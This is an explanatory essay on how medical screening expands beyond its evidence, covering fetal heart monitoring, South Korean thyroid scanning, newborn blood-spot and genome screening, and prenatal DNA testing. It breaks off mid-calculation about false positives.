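Continuous fetal heart monitoring dates from the 1960s and became widespread in the 1970s. Nelson, Sartwelle and Rouse (2016) write in *Electronic fetal monitoring, cerebral palsy, and caesarean section* that its developers meant it for babies at increased risk, but that it soon became standard. Early supporters expected it to largely eliminate cerebral palsy, a lifelong disorder of movement that doctors then blamed mainly on lack of oxygen at birth. Nobody ran trials first, because doctors thought it unethical to deny the control group the expected benefit. Physician's Weekly, a medical news outlet, gives the original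 aim as preventing sudden death during labour. If that is correct, monitoring expanded to preventing cerebral palsy as well as to babies at lower risk.

Official advice soon conflicted. In 1979 an American report accepted periodic listening for women at low risk, but in 1980 a British committee wanted continuous recording to become part of the care of all babies. Boylan, MacDonald and colleagues (1985) quote both in *The Dublin Randomised Controlled Trial of Intrapartum Electronic Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, and ran their trial because of this continuing controversy.

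The results did not slow adoption in the United States. Coughlin and Huntzinger (2005), in *ACOG Recommendations for Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, report that 62% of pregnant women had electronic monitoring in 1988, three years after the trial, and 85% in 2002. The figure is now nearly 90%, according to *Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (2025), the current guideline of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG).

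### What the trials found

The Dublin trial randomised almost 13,000 women to continuous monitoring or intermittent listening. If a trace looked worrying, doctors could test a drop of blood from the baby's scalp before deciding whether to operate. GFMER's *The Dublin randomized controlled trial of intrapartum heart rate monitoring*, a summary from a medical-education foundation in Geneva, lists 12 babies with seizures in the monitored group and 27 in the other. Caesarean rates were similar in the two groups (2.4% and 2.2%), but forceps deliveries were more common in the monitored group (8.2% against 6.3%).

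Newborn seizures can be a sign of brain injury, so the result suggested that monitoring might also prevent cerebral palsy. Grant, O'Brien and colleagues (1989), in *Cerebral palsy among children born during the Dublin randomised trial*, followed the children to age four and found 12 cases in the monitored group and 10 in the other group. Sixteen of the 22 children had shown no sign of oxygen shortage during birth. Monitoring apparently prevented seizures that don't lead to cerebral palsy, or prevented too few to affect the total number of cases.

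Alfirevic and colleagues' 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, is the latest in its series. It covers 13 trials and more than 37,000 women. The table gives rounded results per 1,000 births from the trials that compared continuous monitoring with intermittent listening.

| Outcome | Intermittent listening | Continuous monitoring | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
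|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn seizures | 3 | 1 to 2 | 0.50 (0.31 to 0.80) |
| Deaths around birth | 3 | 3 | 0.86 (0.59 to 1.23) |
| Cerebral palsy | 3 | 4 | 1.75 (0.84 to 3.63) |
| Caesareans | 36 | 59 | 1.63 (1.29 to 2.07) |
| Forceps or vacuum births | 102 | 118 | 1.15 (1.01 to 1.33) |

On these figures, monitoring 1,000 women leads to about 23 additional caesareans and prevents seizures in one or two babies. Alfirevic and colleagues rate the evidence on seizures as moderate in quality and the rest as low. Most of the trials took place before 1994, and the Dublin trial dominates the results. Unlike most modern wards, those in Dublin gave every woman one-to-one care throughout labour. Very few women in that trial had a caesarean, whereas about a third of American babies are now delivered by caesarean.

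### Why nearly every alarm is false

The monitor predicts cerebral palsy poorly mainly because the condition is rare. *Uncertain value of electronic fetal monitoring in predicting cerebral palsy* (1996) drew on the records of 155,636 children born in four Californian counties. Among babies born singly and weighing at least 2.5 kilograms, the researchers found 95 with moderate or severe cerebral palsy, 78 of whom had a monitor during labour. Of these 78, 21 had repeated late decelerations or reduced variability on their traces, and the other 57 had neither. These warning signs also appeared in roughly 11,000 babies who did not develop the condition, so only about one in 500 babies with a warning sign (0.19%) had cerebral palsy.

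Repeated late decelerations were associated with roughly four times the odds of cerebral palsy, but four times a risk of one in 2,000 is only one in 500.

Even a much better monitor would give mostly false alarms, because few babies are harmed by lack of oxygen at birth. *Forensic Analysis of Umbilical and Newborn Blood Gas Values for Infants* puts cerebral palsy at about 2 per 1,000 births, a rate that has hardly changed since the early 1970s, and attributes only 10 to 20% of cases to lack of oxygen at birth. In 10,000 births, about 20 children would be affected, and a faster delivery might have helped perhaps three of them. A monitor that detected all three and gave a false alarm in only 5% of other labours would still produce about 500 false alarms.

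The Californian figure may overstate the number of false alarms. Doctors could see the traces and act on them, so some babies counted as false alarms may have escaped injury because they were delivered quickly. *Long-term neurological health of the term offspring born via cesarean section* (2026) found no link between an emergency caesarean for a worrying trace and later neurological illness, but this too could mean either that the alarms were false or that the operations worked. Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing everyone in one group with everyone in the other. They found no reduction in cerebral palsy, although only two measured it.

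### Whether a computer could read the trace better

Doctors often disagree about how to interpret the same trace, and one doctor may interpret it differently on another day. If babies were harmed because staff overlooked warning signs, software that pointed them out should help. *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)* (INFANT Collaborative Group, 2017) tested this in 47,062 women at 24 maternity units in Britain and Ireland. All the women had continuous monitoring. For half of them, software also analysed the trace and displayed a blue, yellow or red alert depending on how serious the pattern was, and staff decided how to respond.

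A poor outcome, meaning death, brain injury or certain serious illnesses soon after birth, occurred in 172 babies in the software group and 171 in the other, or 0.7% of each. The software did not change the number of operative deliveries either, and the children's development at age two was similar in both groups. The trial rules out a large benefit from this program, but it cannot show why the program failed. Staff may already have been noticing most of the patterns, or they may have responded too slowly, or the patterns may not predict well enough which babies are in danger. ACOG now recommends against relying mainly on computerised interpretation.

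### Why hospitals kept the monitor

Fear of litigation is the usual explanation. Sartwelle and Johnston (2018), in *Continuous Electronic Fetal Monitoring during Labor*, call monitoring "the cornerstone for cerebral palsy litigation". A child with severe cerebral palsy needs care for life, and lawyers can search hours of recorded heartbeat for the moment when the doctor should have operated. Omitting the monitor also carries legal risk. De Vries, Kane Low and colleagues (2025) report in *When Evidence Fails to Change Practice* that their earlier research found American courts usually side with common practice when it conflicts with good evidence. Once most hospitals monitor everyone, a doctor who follows the evidence may therefore be harder to defend than one who follows common practice.

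De Vries and colleagues also spent 121 hours observing a large American maternity unit, and found that litigation was only part of the explanation. The unit's own policy supported intermittent listening for healthy women, but most of them got continuous monitoring anyway. Screens at the nurses' station let one person watch several patients, while listening required someone to keep returning to the bedside. Listening also required doctors to trust that a nurse they might barely know had heard a normal heartbeat. Younger staff had little training in intermittent listening, and a medical student who had been on the unit for five weeks did not know what it was. An admission test put every woman on the monitor for about 20 minutes, and it was often easier to leave her on it.

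Obstetricians on the unit objected to the idea that they were mainly protecting themselves. One had cared for a mother whose baby died after intermittent monitoring, and argued that a parent can recover from an unwanted caesarean but not from a baby's death. The trials do not rule out that continuous monitoring prevents some deaths. Deaths around birth are so rare that the Cochrane result is compatible with anything from 41% fewer deaths to 23% more, and a trial able to detect a 15% reduction would need more than 400,000 women. *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*, the protocol for INFANT, cites an older pooled analysis in which monitoring cut the odds of death from lack of oxygen during labour by 58%, though the confidence interval ran from 2% to 83%.

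Defenders also cite *Electronic fetal heart rate monitoring and its relationship to neonatal and infant mortality* (Chen, Chauhan and colleagues, 2011), which analysed American births in 2004 and found fewer early deaths among monitored babies. OBG Management's *Does electronic fetal heart rate monitoring reduce the risk of neonatal death?* (2011) objected that the randomised trials do not support this finding. The objection is sound, because 89% of babies had monitoring and the remaining 11% may have differed in ways the records did not capture. Monitoring may still reduce deaths slightly, and that possibility makes its routine use easier to defend than the cerebral palsy results suggest.

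Guidelines have moved only partly toward intermittent listening. ACOG says that it "may be used" for women at low risk who are not receiving oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions, if the woman and her doctor decide on it together. ACOG also reports that worrying traces account for 27.3% of first caesareans in the United States. British guidance more firmly advises staff to offer intermittent listening to women at low risk, but the criteria in force when INFANT was planned still assigned about 60% of women in labour to continuous monitoring. NICE's *Fetal monitoring in labour*, the current guideline for the health service, starts with an assessment of each woman's risk. In November 2025, NICE clarified that any late deceleration is a red feature, even if it is brief and does not recur, according to its *Update information*. This may identify some babies in trouble earlier, but it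 also lowers the threshold for an alarm that is usually false.

### Thyroid ultrasound in South Korea

South Korea's national cancer screening programme, launched in 1999, did not include the thyroid, but ultrasound was cheap and clinics offered it to people who came for other checks. Women often had their thyroid scanned when they went for breast screening. Doctors normally use the scan to examine a lump that someone has already noticed. In healthy people it also reveals tiny papillary cancers, a common type that usually grows very slowly.

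Gilbert Welch, who also estimated overdiagnosis from PSA testing, told The ASCO Post (*South Korean study sparks warnings about the hazards of overscreening*) that the scans fitted the general promotion of screening and brought in "a fair amount of money afterward" from nodules and biopsies. *Nationwide cohort study on the epidemiology and survival outcomes of thyroid cancer* confirms that incidence in 2011 was 15 times that of 1993. *A qualitative study of women's views on overdiagnosis and screening* reports that more than 40,000 people were diagnosed with thyroid cancer in 2011, and that the share of tumours smaller than a centimetre grew from 6% in 1962 to 43% in 2009.

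Deaths from thyroid cancer stayed flat, the usual sign of overdiagnosis. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* gives another reason to suspect it. People with high incomes had more screening, more thyroid cancer and more surgical complications, but people with low incomes were more likely to die of the disease. In the same comparison for lung cancer and stroke, people with high incomes had fewer cases and fewer deaths.

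Surgery did lasting harm. Lumley (2014), in *What overdiagnosis looks like*, quotes an analysis of insurance claims from more than 15,000 Koreans who had thyroid operations. Of these patients, 11% had damage to the neighbouring glands that control calcium, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. Most patients also need replacement hormones for life. Medical Xpress' *Screening to blame for thyroid cancer 'epidemic' in South Korea* (2016) reports that the economic burden of thyroid cancer rose from $257 million in 2000 to $1,724 million in 2010.

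In March 2014 a group of Korean doctors publicly advised against scanning healthy people. In November, *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) brought the case to international attention in the New England Journal of Medicine. Operations fell by about a third within a year, and in December 2015 a follow-up appeared, *South Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic": Turning the Tide* (Ahn and Welch, 2015). In the income study, incidence fell from 115.0 per 100,000 people in 2012 to 63.5 in 2015, and surgical complications also became less common. Both declines were steeper among the wealthy, who had been having the most scans.

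The warning does not account for the whole decline. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* dates its start to 2012 or 2013, when overdiagnosis was still a minor issue among Korean doctors and most of those who treated thyroid cancer saw no evidence against screening. Guidelines had already discouraged biopsies of the smallest nodules in 2010, which may explain some of the early fall. The public debate probably accelerated a decline that had already begun.

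The reversal was also incomplete. Incidence levelled off after 2015, and *Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer* reports that in 2018 thyroid cancer was still the most common cancer in Korean women, ahead of breast cancer. There is also some concern that doctors now miss dangerous tumours. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, a study that followed 434,228 patients, found that mortality from the disease was lowest in 2013 and then rose until 2018. This may be partly because doctors diagnosed fewer harmless cancers, which raises the death rate among patients even if no more people die. The researchers say the question needs further study.

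### Why one use shrank and the other did not

The expansion of fetal monitoring lasted and that of thyroid scanning was reversed, even though the evidence against monitoring was stronger. It came from a dozen randomised trials, while the case against thyroid scans rested on population statistics. However, monitoring has one proven benefit, fewer seizures, and nobody has shown a comparable benefit from scanning healthy thyroids.

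Stopping was also much easier in South Korea. Clinics lost income, but healthy people who read the news could decline the scan, and nothing had to replace it. A hospital that gives up routine monitoring needs more bedside staff who know how to check the fetal heart by listening. The women who bear the surgical risk have little say in how they are monitored. De Vries and colleagues found that staff rarely asked them which method they preferred, although more than 80% of women in an earlier survey thought staff should obtain consent.

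The harm was also easier to see in South Korea, where thyroid cancer diagnoses rose fifteenfold while deaths from the disease did not change. Caesareans have increased for many reasons, so it is harder to tell how much of the rise is due to monitoring. A mother who has an unnecessary caesarean usually goes home with a healthy baby and may well believe that the monitor saved it, as many men believe that the PSA test saved them.

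The two tests differ even more in the blame doctors face for not using them. Few patients whose thyroid cancer turns out to be dangerous will accuse a doctor of failing to offer a scan that was never part of the national programme. When a baby suffers brain damage, the parents, and later a court, will ask what the staff did in a particular hour. But fear of blame cannot fully explain why continuous monitoring has lasted, because the British health service also pays out large sums over birth injuries and still advises intermittent listening for women at low risk. On the American unit, a committee changed the default order in the electronic record to intermittent monitoring, so staff had to enter a risk factor to order continuous monitoring. Use of intermittent listening rose among the women suited to it, although the law had not changed.

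## Newborn blood spots: from one disease to many, and from screening to other uses

Newborn screening has grown partly because the blood has already been collected, much as South Korean clinics scanned healthy thyroids partly because the patient and the ultrasound machine were already in the room. In most rich countries, a nurse pricks every baby's heel in the first days of life and dries a few drops of blood on a paper card. Laboratories originally tested the blood for one disease and now test it for dozens. Researchers are sequencing newborns' genomes to look for hundreds of diseases, and some American states have kept the used cards for years and passed them on for other purposes.

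### The Guthrie test

Babies with phenylketonuria (PKU) cannot break down phenylalanine, an amino acid found in ordinary protein. It builds up and damages the brain within months. A low-protein diet prevents this, but only if it begins before symptoms appear. In the early 1960s Robert Guthrie, working in Buffalo, New York, devised a cheap test for PKU. The laboratory placed a disc of dried blood on a plate containing bacteria and a chemical that stopped them growing. Phenylalanine counteracts the chemical, so bacteria grew in a ring around any disc with a high level of phenylalanine.

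PKU fits Wilson and Jungner's principles about as well as any disease could. It is rare, but the harm is severe and the treatment works. *Neonatal and carrier screening for rare diseases* (Cornel, Rigter and colleagues, 2020) reports 1 to 5 cases per 10,000 births. New York began screening in 1965. *Newborn disease screening* (Olson, 2026) quotes a geneticist who says that people with PKU born before screening typically have severe intellectual disabilities and live in group homes. Children who start the diet at once can expect a normal life.

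American states generally screen newborns without asking parents for consent. Currier (2022), in *Newborn Screening Is on a Collision Course with Public Health Ethics*, gives the usual justification that the diseases are so serious, urgent and treatable that nearly all parents would agree if they had time to consider it. This argument is convincing for PKU, but a state that adds another disease needs to show that the argument holds for that disease too.

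Even PKU screening detected some babies its founders were not looking for, who had raised phenylalanine but a milder condition that does not need such a strict diet.

### Many diseases in one run

Guthrie's method needed a separate test for each disease. Tandem mass spectrometry, which newborn programmes introduced in the 1990s, removed that limit. The machine gives the molecules in a blood sample an electric charge, sorts them by mass, breaks them up and sorts the fragments by mass. The masses of a molecule and its fragments together identify the substance, and the strength of the signal shows how much is present. One run takes a few minutes and measures dozens of substances, each of which may point to a different disease.

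Adding a disease to the panel now cost very little. Dondorp and de Wert (2022), in *Towards responsible ctDNA-based multi-cancer screening*, describe how the question changed from what to test for to what, if anything, to exclude. Instead of supporters having to show that a new test helps, opponents now have to explain why a laboratory should ignore something it can easily measure.

Cornel and colleagues identify four screening criteria whose meaning shifted as the panels grew.

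The criterion of an accepted treatment originally meant an intervention that prevents death or disability. Some added diseases meet this criterion because new treatments have made them worth finding early. Many screening panels now include severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID), in which a baby has almost no working immune system, because a transplant can cure it. But rare diseases have few patients to study, and countries differ in how much evidence they require. Some advocates would also replace the treatment criterion with "actionability", which covers anything useful a family could do with the result.

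The criterion of a suitable test was based on the assumption that each test would screen for one disease. A panel may be accurate for one condition and inaccurate for another, even though the same machine produces both results.

Newborn screening was originally meant to benefit the babies being tested. Advocates now count benefits to the family as well. An early diagnosis can spare parents years of hospital visits seeking an explanation, and can let them know before they conceive again that another child could have the same disorder. These benefits are real, but parents can get some of them in other ways, such as carrier testing before pregnancy, to which they can consent.

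Screening for X-linked adrenoleukodystrophy, which can destroy a boy's brain in childhood, can include babies who are unlikely to benefit themselves. The United States added the disease to its federal screening list in 2016. According to the evidence review, girls were not a target because those affected seldom have symptoms before adulthood, if ever. American programmes test girls anyway, and supporters point out that a girl's result may reveal an affected brother. Currier objects that boys get nearly all of the benefit while girls bear most of the burden. The Dutch programme avoids this by counting the X chromosomes in each sample and continuing the test only if there is only one.

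Programme evaluation, the last of the four criteria, has lagged behind the other three. Measuring whether screening helped a child takes years of follow-up, and Cornel and colleagues found hardly any registries of long-term outcomes. Programmes that claim to benefit families seldom measure that benefit either.

### Krabbe disease in New York

Babies with the infantile form of Krabbe disease lack an enzyme called GALC, so a toxic fat called psychosine builds up and kills nerve cells. Without treatment, most of these babies die by about age two. A transplant of blood-forming stem cells can slow the disease if done in the first weeks of life, before symptoms appear.

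New York's legislature ordered screening from August 2006 after parents campaigned for it. Wilcken (2018), in *Newborn Screening for Lysosomal Disease*, regards the programme as carefully designed and extremely well run. These are its results for the first eight years, mostly from Currier's summary:

| Stage | Babies |
|---|---|
| Screened | 2,090,910 |
| Retested for low enzyme activity | 10,199 |
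| Given a DNA test | 620 |
| Referred to specialists | 348 |
| At moderate or high risk, but without symptoms | 46 |
| Confirmed early infantile disease | 5 |
| Received a transplant | 4 |
| Survived the transplant | 2 |

Only 1.4% of the referred babies had the disease the programme screened for. Two of the four who had transplants died of complications, and the child whose family declined a transplant also died. According to Wilcken, both survivors have moderate to severe developmental and motor problems. Screening probably extended the two survivors' lives, but it is hard to say that it clearly helped any of the five children.

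Screening also left the parents of the 46 children without symptoms watching apparently healthy children for signs of a fatal disease. Krabbe disease can begin later in childhood or in adulthood, and doctors cannot tell from a newborn's low enzyme activity when it will begin, or whether it ever will. Wilcken uses the term "mission creep" for the expansion of newborn screening's aims from finding sick babies to identifying people who might fall ill decades later. In 2018, she thought that Krabbe screening possibly should not continue.

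Pompe disease, a muscle disorder, raises the same problem because only about 28% of cases begin in infancy. Treatment keeps many of those babies alive, but doctors disagree about how to monitor people with the later form and when to treat them. Currier compares screening these people at birth to enrolling them in a clinical trial without consent.

Krabbe screening later improved because its supporters narrowed the target. The Advisory Committee on Heritable Disorders in Newborns and Children (ACHDNC) reviewed candidates for the federal screening list, which most states largely follow. The committee rejected Krabbe disease in 2010 and again in 2023, according to HRSA, the agency that housed it. After the patient charity Hunter's Hope lost the second vote 8 to 7, supporters submitted a new proposal in July 2023, limited to the infantile form. Laboratories would measure psychosine in babies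 with low enzyme activity and refer only those with psychosine levels at or above 10 nanomoles per litre.

Kemper, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Expedited Evidence-Based Review of Newborn Screening for Krabbe Disease*, applied that threshold to the records of nine states that had screened 3.55 million babies. The threshold would have flagged 13 babies, of whom 11 had infantile Krabbe disease. The other two were false alarms because a laboratory had contaminated their samples. It would not have flagged 33 babies with known or suspected later-onset disease. New York screened about 572,000 babies between 2021 and September 2023 and found no infantile cases.

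Seven of the 11 babies had transplants, and six were alive at ages two to five. Three families declined, and there was no information about the remaining child. A separate follow-up of six transplanted children found deficits in all of them, especially in movement, though about half did adequately in areas such as communication and school. *Survival benefit and immune-related toxicities after hematopoietic stem cell transplantation*, a 2026 meta-analysis, puts five-year survival after a transplant at 80% but finds the effect on the nervous system much less certain. Screening for the infantile form therefore prolongs life, but parents may reasonably disagree about whether that justifies a dangerous procedure followed by serious disability.

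The higher threshold has a drawback as well, because it would have missed twins reported by Pennsylvania with psychosine levels near 5. Their doctors considered them at high risk of a form that begins in late infancy, and both had transplants at about 100 days.

ACHDNC (2024) recommended the narrower version in a letter to the health secretary, citing "moderate certainty of significant benefits". The committee had voted against the advice of its own liaisons to the review, whose slides recommended leaving the disease off the list (ACHDNC, 2024). Five of the eight outside experts who advised the reviewers had also nominated the disease. That is hard to avoid when so few people know a disease well, but it gave supporters a strong voice in the review. The Department of Health and Human Services (2024) accepted the recommendation in July.

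The department disbanded the committee in April 2025 and added two more diseases that December without a committee vote. One was Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In 2020, Cornel and colleagues had used it as an example of a condition without effective treatment, for which the argument for screening was that it would spare families a long search for a diagnosis. The other was metachromatic leukodystrophy (MLD), a fatal brain disease for which the FDA had approved a gene therapy in 2024.

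Britain decided differently on MLD at almost the same time. The UK National Screening Committee's *Minutes published of UK NSC November 2025 meeting* (2026) report that the committee again advised against screening, but planned to study MLD and other rare diseases within the existing blood-spot programme. This is a sensible compromise for a disease too rare for an ordinary trial, provided the committee is willing to stop if the results are poor. Britain does add diseases to newborn screening, and in July 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care's *Every baby in England to get life-saving genetic test from birth* (2026) announced that all babies in England would be screened for spinal muscular atrophy, which destroys the nerves that control muscles.

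### Sequencing the genome at birth

Genome sequencing can make the list of screened diseases far longer, because it can in principle screen for any disease with a known genetic cause, while mass spectrometry can detect only diseases that leave a chemical trace in the blood.

Researchers plan to enrol 100,000 babies in GUARDIAN, a study in New York City. Its partners include the state health department and two companies that profit from sequencing, Illumina and GeneDx. *Expanded Newborn Screening Using Genome Sequencing for Early Actionable Conditions* reports on the first 4,000 babies. Researchers approached 5,555 families, and 72% agreed to take part. They tested every enrolled baby for 156 early-onset conditions with established interventions, and offered parents optional testing for another 99 disorders of brain development associated with seizures. About 91% of participating parents accepted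 the optional tests.

The test was positive in 3.7% of babies. CLP Magazine reports that 120 babies had a serious condition, and that standard screening had also found only 10 of them. Most of the positives were for G6PD deficiency, a common enzyme deficiency that can cause anaemia after certain drugs or foods, though many people with it never have problems. Dark Daily reports that the positive rate falls to 0.6% without it, about twice that of standard screening. One of the remaining babies had a form of SCID that the standard test had missed, and early diagnosis gave that child a much better chance of a successful transplant.

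GUARDIAN has no comparison group, and its main outcome is the share of babies who test positive. It can show that sequencing finds disease, but it cannot directly measure how much the babies' health improves as a result. Researchers expanded the study without waiting for that evidence. Clinical Trials Arena's *GeneDx reveals new findings from newborn genetic screening study* reports that the panel had grown to more than 460 conditions by the time 13,000 babies had joined.

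England's Generation Study, run by Genomics England with the National Health Service, also aims to recruit 100,000 babies. It usually takes blood from the umbilical cord. *Assessment of the variant prioritization strategy for genomic newborn screening* describes a list of 209 severe conditions, chosen because early treatment is available to all patients and could improve the outcome. According to Digital Health's *Major genomics data study hits recruitment milestone*, the study had recruited 52,000 babies and returned 36,000 results by March 2026. Of those results, 128, or about one in 280, indicated a possible condition. The NHS Genomics Education Programme had told staff in *The Generation Study* to expect about one in 100.

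Two other programmes show how much these rates vary. *Feasibility and clinical utility of expanded genomic newborn screening* (2025) describes Early Check in North Carolina, and *A Genomic Sequencing Approach to Newborn Mass Screening and Its Opportunities* reports on a programme that sequenced only the protein-coding part of the genome.

| Programme | Results | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Generation Study | 36,000 | 0.4% |
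| Early Check | 1,979 | 2.5% |
| GUARDIAN, first group | about 4,000 | 3.7% |
| Protein-coding genes only | 4,054 | 13.4% |

The 37-fold difference between England and the last row reflects which conditions each programme chose and its standard for reporting a variant, not how healthy the babies are. Penetrance, the probability that a variant causes disease in someone who has it, is also probably lower in healthy newborns than in the affected families where geneticists have mostly measured it.

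The Generation Study is collecting health information on all its babies, including those with negative results. This should reveal the cases that sequencing missed, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *The Generation Study exploring genome sequencing in newborns* (2025). It will take time, and some of the diseases are so rare that even 100,000 babies may include no cases. Genomics England's *Generation Study* records staff concerns from an evaluation of the study that gaps in knowledge about penetrance could cause parents needless anxiety, and that the babies were not also having expanded biochemical tests for comparison.

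Governments and researchers are already planning beyond these studies. The Independent reports that the British government hopes eventually to offer sequencing to every newborn, although the Generation Study is meant to establish whether it should. In the United States, *Oregon Newborns Can Soon Get Free Screening for 800 Genetic Conditions* (Megaw, 2026) describes BRIDGES-NBS, a national study of screening for about 800 conditions that can affect babies in their first year. Harvard Gazette's *Screening newborns for cancer risk* (2026) describes a proposal to test the routine blood samples for inherited cancer risk, which might help 1,000 children a year. As of January 2026, *Integrating the Genomic Revolution into Newborn Screening* found no government that required sequencing as the first test for newborns.

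### What happens to the cards

Laboratories use only part of each blood spot, and many programmes keep the rest, at first to repeat a doubtful test or check the quality of their work. Stored spots are also valuable for research, because they come from nearly the whole population and date from before anyone fell ill. For example, researchers used them to study psychosine in babies who later developed Krabbe disease, although it may have degraded in storage. But the parents had not agreed to research, and in most American states they had not agreed to the original test either.

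Texas parents sued the state in 2009 for storing newborn blood spots without consent. The state settled and destroyed more than five million spots. Journalists then discovered that it had given several hundred to a military laboratory that was building a DNA database for forensic identification.

In Michigan, parents challenged the blood test and the storage of the cards. Currier describes an early ruling in which the federal appeals court declined to decide whether drawing the blood violated the parents' right to direct their children's medical care. The state agreed in 2022 to destroy about three million spots, and a district judge later ruled for the parents on much of the remaining dispute. In 2025 the appeals court reversed that decision and allowed the programme to continue.

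In New Jersey, police investigating a 1996 sexual assault obtained a blood spot collected about nine years earlier from a suspect's child, and used its DNA to link the father to the crime. The state kept each card for 23 years at the time. Parents sued in 2023, and the next year New Jersey cut the period to two years for most babies and tightened the rules on police access.

Research and police use deserve different treatment. Researchers can often work without names, while police want to identify someone, who may be a relative who never gave a sample. Researchers can also ask parents first, as Early Check did when it sequenced leftover spots only from babies whose parents had consented online. Police cases may be few, but they could undermine screening. Currier fears that another court might strike down compulsory testing, and babies with PKU would then suffer brain damage that a heel prick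 could have prevented.

### When a panel is worth having but some of its items are not

Suppose a panel tests for two diseases. Screening for the first saves ten children and seriously harms one, while screening for the second saves nobody and harms three. Evaluators who looked only at the panel's totals, ten saved and four harmed, would probably approve it, although dropping the second disease would spare three children without reducing the number saved. This bundled-test problem is most likely to arise where adding an item costs little, because there is then little financial reason to examine each one.

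False alarms also add up as a panel grows, which is easy to miss because each new disease adds only a few. If a panel covers 200 diseases, each affecting one baby in 100,000, and the test for each wrongly flags only one healthy baby in 10,000, then screening 100,000 babies finds at most 200 true cases and produces about 2,000 false alarms, ten for each disease.

Laboratories can limit the harm by programming the analysis to filter out results that would not help the baby. Dondorp and de Wert report that some critics of this approach argue that parents have a right to information about their child, and others that finding untreatable cases helps researchers develop treatments. The second argument is a good reason to invite families into a study, but not to test every baby without asking. The same dispute has arisen over prenatal tests that cover the whole genome.

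Multi-cancer blood tests raise the same problem in adults. Tumours shed DNA fragments into the blood, and these tests look for patterns in them that suggest cancer and indicate where it started. Dondorp and de Wert point out that cancer is many diseases, so one blood sample may reveal a bowel cancer that surgeons can cure, a prostate cancer that would never have caused harm, or a pancreatic cancer that doctors cannot treat effectively even when found early. The tests they reviewed identified the organ correctly in 82 to 93% of cases, and a wrong answer can lead to scans and biopsies in the wrong place. Sensitivity was fairly low for early cancers, so people who test negative still need their usual screening, but some may feel reassured and skip it.

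The largest test of the idea so far is NHS-Galleri, a randomised trial of about 140,000 people in England aged 50 to 79 who had no symptoms of cancer. It measured whether yearly testing with Galleri, made by the American company GRAIL, reduced the number of cancers diagnosed at stage III or IV, when they are harder to cure. In February 2026 GRAIL announced that the trial had not shown a statistically significant reduction. The company emphasised a fall in diagnoses at stage IV, the most advanced. Both findings can be true, because a cancer found at stage III instead of stage IV leaves the combined total unchanged. That total also combines cancers for which earlier detection may help a great deal with others for which it may not help at all, so even a clear reduction would not have shown which cancers belong in the test.

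## Prenatal blood tests: from Down's syndrome to the whole genome

The placenta sheds DNA into the mother's blood, and since 2011 laboratories have used this DNA to screen for Down's syndrome, which results from a third copy of chromosome 21. Non-invasive prenatal testing (NIPT), as this is called, works very well for Down's syndrome. Doctors first offered it mainly to women at high risk and later, in several countries, to every pregnant woman. Meanwhile, laboratories extended it to much rarer conditions, for which most positive results can be wrong. Few of these conditions are treatable, so the expansion has reopened an old argument about what prenatal screening is for.

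### Counting fragments

Researchers discovered fetal DNA in the mother's blood plasma in 1997 (Lo, 2016, *Noninvasive prenatal testing complicated by maternal malignancy*). The plasma contains short fragments of DNA, most of them from the mother's own cells. Typically about a tenth come from the placenta, which usually has the same chromosomes as the fetus.

The laboratory reads millions of DNA fragments without separating the mother's from the placenta's, works out which chromosome each came from, and counts them. If a tenth of the DNA comes from a placenta with three copies of chromosome 21, the sample averages 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1 copies instead of 2, an excess of 5%.

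Among 10 million fragments, about 130,000 would normally come from chromosome 21. Chance typically shifts that count by a few hundred, while the extra chromosome adds about 6,500, so it is easy to detect. A missing stretch of three million DNA letters, a thousandth of the genome, is much harder to detect. About 10,000 fragments would normally come from that stretch, and the deletion removes 500 of them, while chance typically shifts the count by 100. Reading more fragments makes the deletion easier to detect but costs more.

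*Limits to the scope of non-invasive prenatal testing (NIPT)* (Kater-Kuipers, Bunnik and colleagues, 2018) explains that even a clear signal is not a diagnosis. Sometimes only the placenta has the abnormality and the fetus is healthy. The signal can also come from a twin that died early in the pregnancy, an unusual chromosome of the mother's own, or a tumour she does not know about. To make a diagnosis, a doctor has to take a sample of the fluid around the fetus (amniocentesis) or of the placenta (chorionic villus sampling). The paper puts the risk of miscarriage from these procedures at 0.1 to 0.2%. Health services introduced NIPT largely to spare women that risk, because the older combined test of blood markers and an ultrasound scan gave many more false alarms.

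### From high-risk pregnancies to all of them

NIPT went on sale in the United States in 2011 and soon spread to over 60 countries, according to *Implementing non-invasive prenatal testing for aneuploidy in a national healthcare system*. The Netherlands introduced it in 2014, but only for women at high risk, including those whose combined test had estimated a risk of at least 1 in 200. Some women at lower risk went abroad for it. In April 2017 a national study, TRIDENT-2, opened the test to women regardless of risk, and Belgium began offering it to pregnant women that July. The Dutch programme dropped the combined test in October 2021.

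Other countries were more cautious. In *NIPT and the concerns regarding ‘routinisation’*, Horn (2022) lists England, France and Germany among those that paid for NIPT only after an initial risk assessment. Northrop, Eastway and colleagues (2026) note in *The Implementation and Clinical Validation of a Whole-Genome Sequencing Non-Invasive Prenatal Test* that American professional bodies now recommend NIPT for every pregnancy.

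The list of conditions grew at the same time. *Patient experience with non-invasive prenatal testing (NIPT) as a primary screen* reports that laboratories began with trisomy 21, the extra chromosome that causes Down's syndrome. They then added trisomies 18 and 13, which cause the much more severe Edwards' and Patau's syndromes, followed by missing or extra sex chromosomes. More recently they have turned to genome-wide testing, which reports gains and losses on any chromosome, usually only those longer than five to seven million DNA letters. Some companies also sell tests for specific smaller deletions, called microdeletions, and for single-gene disorders.

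Public programmes have been more selective. Dutch women in TRIDENT-2 could choose between a report on the three trisomies and a genome-wide report at no extra cost, according to *Experiences of pregnant women with genome-wide non-invasive prenatal testing*. The laboratories did not analyse the sex chromosomes, which the government's licence did not cover. Where laboratories report everything, the three trisomies can make up less than half of the findings. They accounted for 103 of 236 positive results in *Retrospective analysis of non-invasive prenatal testing*, a 2026 study of 19,835 tests in the Chinese city of Shaoyang.

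### Why most positives for a rare deletion are wrong

Suppose a deletion affects 1 in 20,000 pregnancies, and a test for it has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. If a million women take the test:

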